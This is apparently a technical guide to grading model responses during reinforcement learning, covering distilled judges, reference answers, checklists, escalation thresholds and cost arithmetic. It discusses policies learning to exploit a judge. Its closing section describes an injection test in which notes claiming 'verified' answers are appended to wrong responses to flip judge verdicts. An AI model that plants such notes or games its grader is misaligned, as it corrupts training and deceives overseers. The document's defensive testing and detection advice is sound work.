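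A more direct approach is to remeasure the student's agreement with its teacher during training. Every few hundred steps, the developer samples new pairs from the current policy and has both models judge them. If agreement has fallen well below its starting level, the student needs new labels. Raychev and colleagues couldn't calculate this agreement afterwards because their records didn't identify individual responses, so it is worth saving every pair with its prompt and checkpoint.

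Pairs drawn only from the current policy can fail to reveal the problem, as in the example where every story ends with a twist, so the developer should also pair new responses with the starting policy's responses to the same prompts. If the student rates the new response higher in 85% of pairs and the teacher does so in only 55% (invented figures), the policy has mostly learned to exploit the student. If both rate it higher in 85% of pairs but people don't, the policy is exploiting a weakness they share, and new labels from the same teacher won't fix it.

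## Choosing between a scalar model, a judge and a mixture

A developer can choose the grading method for each prompt, using a program to check some responses, a scalar model to score others, and a reasoning judge to evaluate the rest.

The published figures in this section are accuracies, mostly from decision models. None of the one-pass judges learned from the reasoning judge it was paired with.

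### Four questions for each category

A developer can go through these questions in order for each category of prompts and stop at the first "yes":

| Question | If yes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Can a program check the response? | Run the program | A Python task with unit tests, or a limit of 100 words |
| Does the prompt have one right answer? | Write a reference answer and have a one-pass judge compare each response with it | A mathematics problem with a numerical answer |
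| Does the one-pass judge agree with the teacher almost as often as the teacher's ceiling allows? | Use the one-pass judge alone | Ordinary chat |
| Is the one-pass judge usually unsure when it is wrong? | Use it, and escalate the unsure cases | Following an instruction |

If all four answers are no, the reasoning judge should grade the whole category. This will often be the case for proofs and for long programs without tests.

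Programs come first because they are exact and take little compute. They can also check many explicit instructions, which is useful because escalation works poorly on those. Li and colleagues tested Jev 1.13 on pairs from IFEval, whose prompts set formatting rules. Jev's confidence separated right verdicts from wrong with an area under the ROC curve of 0.57, where 0.5 is chance.

To answer the third question, the developer has to decide in advance how large a gap is acceptable, for instance 3 points below the ceiling. A developer who trains on the scores still needs to remeasure agreement during training.

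### One reference answer for many responses

A reasoning judge that scores 16 responses to a mathematics problem may solve the problem 16 times. Alternatively, a reasoning model can solve it once to produce a reference answer, and a one-pass judge then only has to compare each response's answer with that reference.

Writing a reference takes R units of compute and comparing each of N responses with it takes m, for a total of R + N·m. A reasoning judge that uses g units per response needs N·g. Writing a reference takes about as much compute as one reasoned judgment, so R is close to g and the saving grows with N.

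Subramanian's figures show how much reuse matters. On JudgeBench, where each reference served only one pair, Kev-4B with references by GPT-5.6 cost $4.47 per 1,000 pairs. GPT-5.6 with reasoning cost $6.76 when it judged the pairs itself, so the references saved only a third. The saving was much larger when judges chose the best of 16 responses to 180 prompts from MATH, MMLU-Pro and GPQA:

| Judge | Chose a correct response | Cost per prompt |
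|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, no reasoning | 75.7% | $0.0027 |
| Jev 1.14, with a GPT-5.6 reference | 90.8% | $0.0051 |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 91.2% | $0.0827 |
| Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.6% | $0.1308 |

GPT-5.6's 16 reasoned scores cost $0.0827, or about $0.0052 each. The reference and all 16 of Jev's comparisons together cost slightly less than one of those scores. The 180 prompts are too few to tell whether Jev or GPT-5.6 is more accurate. These costs are based on list prices, and Subramanian had to assume which GPT-5.6 price applied.

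References also remove most of the effect of style, as Kev-4B's results on RM-Bench showed. In the same test, references reduced Jev's gap from 12.9 points to 0.1.

The main risk is a wrong reference. It does more damage than a single wrong verdict because it lowers the score of every correct response to that prompt and rewards any response that makes the same mistake. A developer can have the reference written twice and send the prompt to a reasoning judge if the two answers differ. For 16 responses, writing two references would still take at most about an eighth as much compute as reasoning about each response.

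Reference answers work poorly when a prompt has no single right answer. In RewardBench 2's precise instruction category, Kev-4B chose the best of four responses 50% of the time with a checklist but 28% of the time with a reference, when guessing would give 25%. In the focus category, it scored 70% with a reference and 93% when simply asked to pick the best response.

References also work poorly for code, because a correct program can look different from the reference. Kev-4B with references was right on 79% of JudgeBench's code pairs, compared with 98% for Opus. Unit tests are a better way to check code.

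### Checklists for weaker judges

A checklist divides a judgment into yes/no questions. Subramanian used six general questions, about correctness, the final answer, instructions, completeness, focus and refusals. Haiku 5.5 then wrote three to six more for each prompt, without solving the problem. A decision model estimated the probability of "yes" for each question, and the response's score was the average of the corresponding log-odds.

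Suppose a user asks for three French rivers in alphabetical order (the probabilities are invented):

| Question | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Does it name exactly three rivers? | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Are they all in France? | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Are they in alphabetical order? | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Average log-odds | 2.0 | 1.7 |

Response A probably breaks one of the instructions, but it still wins because its probabilities near 1 on the two easy questions outweigh the low one. If every requirement is essential, a developer could instead rank the responses by their lowest probability, which would favour B.

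Checklists mostly help weak models. They raised accuracy by 8 to 17 points on LLMBar and by 11 to 14 points on RewardBench 2, in each case for four of the weaker decision models. Among the five strongest models, each tested on five benchmarks, the only significant gain was pplx-decider's 6.9 points on RM-Bench. Subramanian suggests that checklists help small models because those models have difficulty comparing responses side by side, and that they give a strong model little new information.

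Haiku's questions cost $0.16 per 1,000 prompts, which is a lot compared with the cost of a small one-pass judge. On RewardBench 2, Kev-4B with a checklist scored 71.0% at $0.34 per 1,000 judgments, while Haiku judging directly scored 76.2% at $0.29. On LLMBar, the checklist scored 7 points higher but cost three times as much. A developer with a weak one-pass judge should therefore try a stronger judge before building checklists.

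### What escalation costs

In escalation, a cheap judge handles every item. If its confidence is below a threshold, a second judge's verdict replaces its own. With a cost of c₁ per item for the first judge, c₂ for the second and a share e of items escalated, the average cost is

c₁ + e·c₂

Li and colleagues applied this to 4,850 items from RewardBench, JudgeBench and HaluEval, a test of whether answers match supplied evidence. Jev 1.13 judged first, and GPT-6 judged the items on which Jev's highest probability was below 0.9:

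| Jev's confidence | Items | Jev's accuracy | GPT-6's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.9 | 3,744 | 94.7% | 94.4% |
| Below 0.9 | 1,106 | 67.7% | 75.0% |

Here e is 22.8%. GPT-6 cost an average of $7.60 per 1,000 items and Jev less than 10 cents, so the formula gives about $1.80 per 1,000. The actual cost was $2.50, because the escalated items took more work than average and GPT-6 cost nearly $11 per 1,000 on them. The right value for c₂ is therefore GPT-6's average cost on the escalated items, which a developer can measure in a trial run.

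The mixture uses Jev's verdicts in the first row and GPT-6's in the second, so its accuracy is 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for GPT-6 alone. Its lead over the second judge is

(1 − e)(a₁ − a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the two judges' accuracies on the accepted items only. A weaker first judge is harmless if it matches the second judge on the items it keeps.

Li and colleagues also fixed a threshold before testing it on 1,610 new pairs. The mixture escalated 31.5% of them. It scored 93.4%, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6, at 41% of the cost. Most of the pairs came from RewardBench, where the mixture escalated a quarter of pairs and beat GPT-6 by 1.3 points. On the JudgeBench pairs, it escalated 65% and scored 0.7 points below GPT-6, a difference that could be due to chance.

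Subramanian used Opus 5.5 with reasoning as the second judge. He chose each threshold on 30% of the prompts and tested it on the rest:

| Test | First judge | Escalated | Mixture | Opus alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | pplx-decider 1.2 | 17% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| LLMBar | Jev 1.14 | 10% | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| LLMBar | Kev-4B | 80% | 91.0% | 91.7% |
| JudgeBench | pplx-decider 1.2 | 41% | 91.5% | 94.4% |
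| JudgeBench | Jev 1.14 | 60% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| JudgeBench | Kev-4B | 67% | 89.5% | 94.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | pplx-decider 1.2 | 6% | 84.7% | 90.5% |
| RewardBench 2 | Jev 1.14 | 0% | 82.0% | 90.5% |
| RewardBench 2 | Kev-4B | 16% | 73.4% | 90.5% |

Kev-4B makes more mistakes and its confidence predicts them less well, so nearly every item has to go to Opus. On RewardBench 2, all three thresholds came within a point of Opus on the items used to choose them but fell 6 to 17 points short on the test items. For Kev-4B, the 78 items used to choose the threshold happened to be easier than the test items.

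A mixture speeds up the typical verdict but does little for the slowest ones, because an escalated item has to wait for both judges. In a live run by Li and colleagues on 510 pairs, the median time fell from 2.10 seconds for GPT-6 alone to 0.27 for the mixture, and the 95th-percentile time fell only from 4.49 seconds to 4.26.

### Setting the threshold

A threshold that looks safe on a small sample may simply have been lucky. Li and colleagues propose a rule that allows for this. On n labelled items, d is 1 where the mixture is right and the second judge wrong, −1 where the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise. The developer chooses the lowest threshold at which

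mean(d) − 1.645·s/√n ≥ −0.02

where s is the standard deviation of d. The left side is an approximate lower limit on the mixture's lead, so the rule tries to keep the loss within 2 points.

On 100 pairs from Preference Proxy Evaluations, the mixture lost two pairs and gained none at a threshold of 0.9. The mean change was −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The lower confidence limit of −0.043 was too low, although the mean alone looked acceptable. The rule therefore uses a threshold of 0.95, at which the mixture lost no pairs.

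In simulations with different samples, thresholds chosen by the mean alone lost more than 2 points 40% to 50% of the time. With 96 labels, the stricter rule lost that much about 5% of the time, or 0.6% of the time when RewardBench and JudgeBench had separate thresholds. A shared threshold is risky because easy items can hide losses on hard ones.

The rule is unreliable when the mixture and the second judge do equally well on every item in the sample. Then s and the lower limit are both zero, as if the result were certain. But a mixture that loses 3% of items overall would show no losses in a sample of 100 about 5% of the time. I would use several hundred labels where errors are serious.

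A developer who only wants to reproduce the teacher's verdicts doesn't need independent labels, because the teacher can supply thousands of verdicts to measure agreement against. If a share e of items is escalated to the teacher and the student agrees with the teacher on a share k of the rest, the mixture's agreement is e + (1 − e)k, ignoring noise in the teacher. With 30% escalated and 97% agreement on the rest, the mixture's agreement is 97.9%.

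The mixture saves less when the first judge is weak. Li and colleagues tested their procedure live on 570 pairs from two new sets, on which Jev, the first judge, was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6. With a separate threshold for each set, the mixture matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, but it sent 74% of pairs on to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the cost.

### Errors that escalation misses

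Escalation can't correct an error that the first judge makes with high confidence. When its confidence was 0.9 or more, Jev 1.13 was wrong on 1.8% of RewardBench pairs and 5.7% of JudgeBench pairs. On RM-Bench, its error rate at that confidence was 1.5% when the right answer was more elaborate than the wrong one, and 7.9% when the right answer was less elaborate.

Skywork V2, the one modern scalar model that Li and colleagues tried as a first judge, had the worse problem of being overconfident on JudgeBench. The natural measure of a scalar model's confidence is the difference between its two scores, and they accepted Skywork V2's verdict when the difference was at least 4, which means a probability of at least 98% under the Bradley–Terry formula. The mixture beat GPT-6 by 2.8 points on RewardBench but lost to it by 6.7 points, or 18 pairs, on JudgeBench. Skywork V2 decided 91 of the 270 JudgeBench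 pairs, so its accuracy on those 91 was about 20 points below GPT-6's.

A student trained on the second judge's own soft labels might have more trustworthy margins, but a developer should still check agreement at wide margins in each category before relying on them.

Escalation also can't correct errors that both judges make. On JudgeBench, Jev made 75 errors, and GPT-6 made 15 of the same ones. On general responses without supporting evidence, Jev agreed with human hallucination labels 53.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 56.0%, both near chance. Jev's confidence averaged 0.91 and did not predict whether it was right. Judging such responses requires either evidence that the judge can check or human graders.

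### Reasoning only when quick answers disagree

A mixture can also be a single model that reasons only some of the time. E-GRM, a judge by Xue and colleagues, first generates five quick answers. If fewer than four agree, it writes several rationales, and a small scoring model picks the best. On MATH, 58% of problems needed no written reasoning.

E-GRM was more accurate than a version that always reasons (78.4% against 75.2%) and faster (2.2 seconds against 3.4), and it used a third less compute. Xue and colleagues claim to cut latency by 62% and compute by 49%, but their own figures imply cuts of 35% and 33%. Their appendix also describes a different rule, which looks for written reasoning in a single first answer, so it isn't clear which rule produced the results.

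Counting how often a judge's verdicts agree works less well for choosing between two responses than for numerical answers. A judge that guesses at random between A and B will give the same verdict at least four times out of five in 37.5% of cases, while guesses at a numerical answer rarely agree that often. For pairs, a developer can read the judge's probability instead, which takes one pass rather than five.

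### A mixed dataset

Suppose a developer needs verdicts on 100,000 pairs of responses to train a policy. The teacher costs $10 per 1,000 pairs, so judging every pair with it would cost $1,000. A scalar student costs $0.05 per 1,000 responses, as does a decision model that compares responses with references. The figures in this example are invented.

The mathematics pairs come from 5,000 problems with 16 responses each, and 1,000 of these problems ask for proofs. The developer has measured agreement in each group:

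| Group | Pairs | Student's agreement | Teacher's ceiling | Choice | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, one final answer | 32,000 | 76% | 95% | Reference answers | $43 |
| Mathematics, proofs | 8,000 | 70% | 93% | Teacher | $80 |
| Safety, a refusal against an answer | 10,000 | 90% | 97% | Student, with some pairs escalated | $66 |
| Safety, other pairs | 10,000 | 93% | 95% | Student | $1 |
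| Chat | 40,000 | 88% | 90% | Student | $4 |

For the 4,000 problems with one final answer, references cost $40 at a cent each, and comparing 16 responses per problem with them, 64,000 comparisons in total, costs about $3. The references can't rank two responses that are both right or both wrong, but the developer can form new pairs by matching a right response with a wrong one from the same 16. Problems that come with trusted answers don't need a reference model, and a program can often do the comparison.

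The student often misjudges proofs even when the margin between its scores is wide, so escalating only the low-confidence cases would miss too many errors. The teacher therefore judges every proof.

In the third group, the student agrees with the teacher on 90% of pairs overall. Agreement is 96% on the 6,000 pairs where the teacher prefers the refusal, but only 82% on the 4,000 where it prefers the answer. The student often favours needless refusals by a wide margin, so a confidence threshold wouldn't catch these errors.

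The developer instead escalates all 6,480 pairs in which the student prefers the refusal. The teacher agrees with the student on 5,760 of them and disagrees on 720. Escalating them costs about $65 and corrects all 720 needless refusals. The remaining errors are the 240 pairs in which the student prefers an answer and the teacher prefers the refusal, so agreement rises to 97.6%. If those 240 are the more dangerous errors, the developer should also escalate the pairs in which the student prefers the answer, which means using the teacher for the whole group. Better labels for harmless requests that sound alarming could later make much of this escalation unnecessary.

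The total is about $194. Measuring the five groups beforehand, with 200 pairs each and eight teacher runs per pair, costs another $80, but the developer doesn't have to repeat the full measurement for every batch.

### Signs that the mixture is failing

The teacher doesn't check the student's verdicts in chat, so the developer should send the teacher a random sample. With 400 pairs per batch, their agreement should stay between about 85% and 91% if the true figure is still 88%. A result below that range suggests that the student is out of date or the prompts have changed. The sample costs $4. The safety pairs that the developer doesn't escalate need the same check.

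It is useful to track how often the teacher reverses the student on escalated pairs. In the example, it reverses 720 of 6,480, or 11%. If that rate rose to 20%, the student's preference for refusals would be doing more harm than before. Most of the money spent on escalation would be going to verdicts the student had already given if the rate fell to 1%.

A reference answer may well be wrong if none of the 16 responses matches it but 12 of them agree on another answer. The problem should then go back for a second solution. The developer shouldn't simply adopt the majority's answer, because the policy could be repeating the same mistake.

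The policy may also learn to write text that influences the judge. Subramanian added to wrong responses a note claiming that someone had verified the answer and that it deserved the better rating. The note reversed 23.3% of Jev 1.14's correct verdicts and 49.0% of Mercury-Decide's, but none of DReX-Max's. For the four main generative judges, the figure was 0.4% to 2.3%. Asking Jev a checklist of questions instead of a direct choice cut its rate to 4.9%.

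Subramanian didn't test scalar models this way, but a developer can easily do so before training a policy by adding such notes to responses known to be wrong and checking whether their scores rise. During training, the developer can search the highest-scoring responses for phrases like "verified" or "note to the evaluator" to check whether the policy has learned to add such notes itself.
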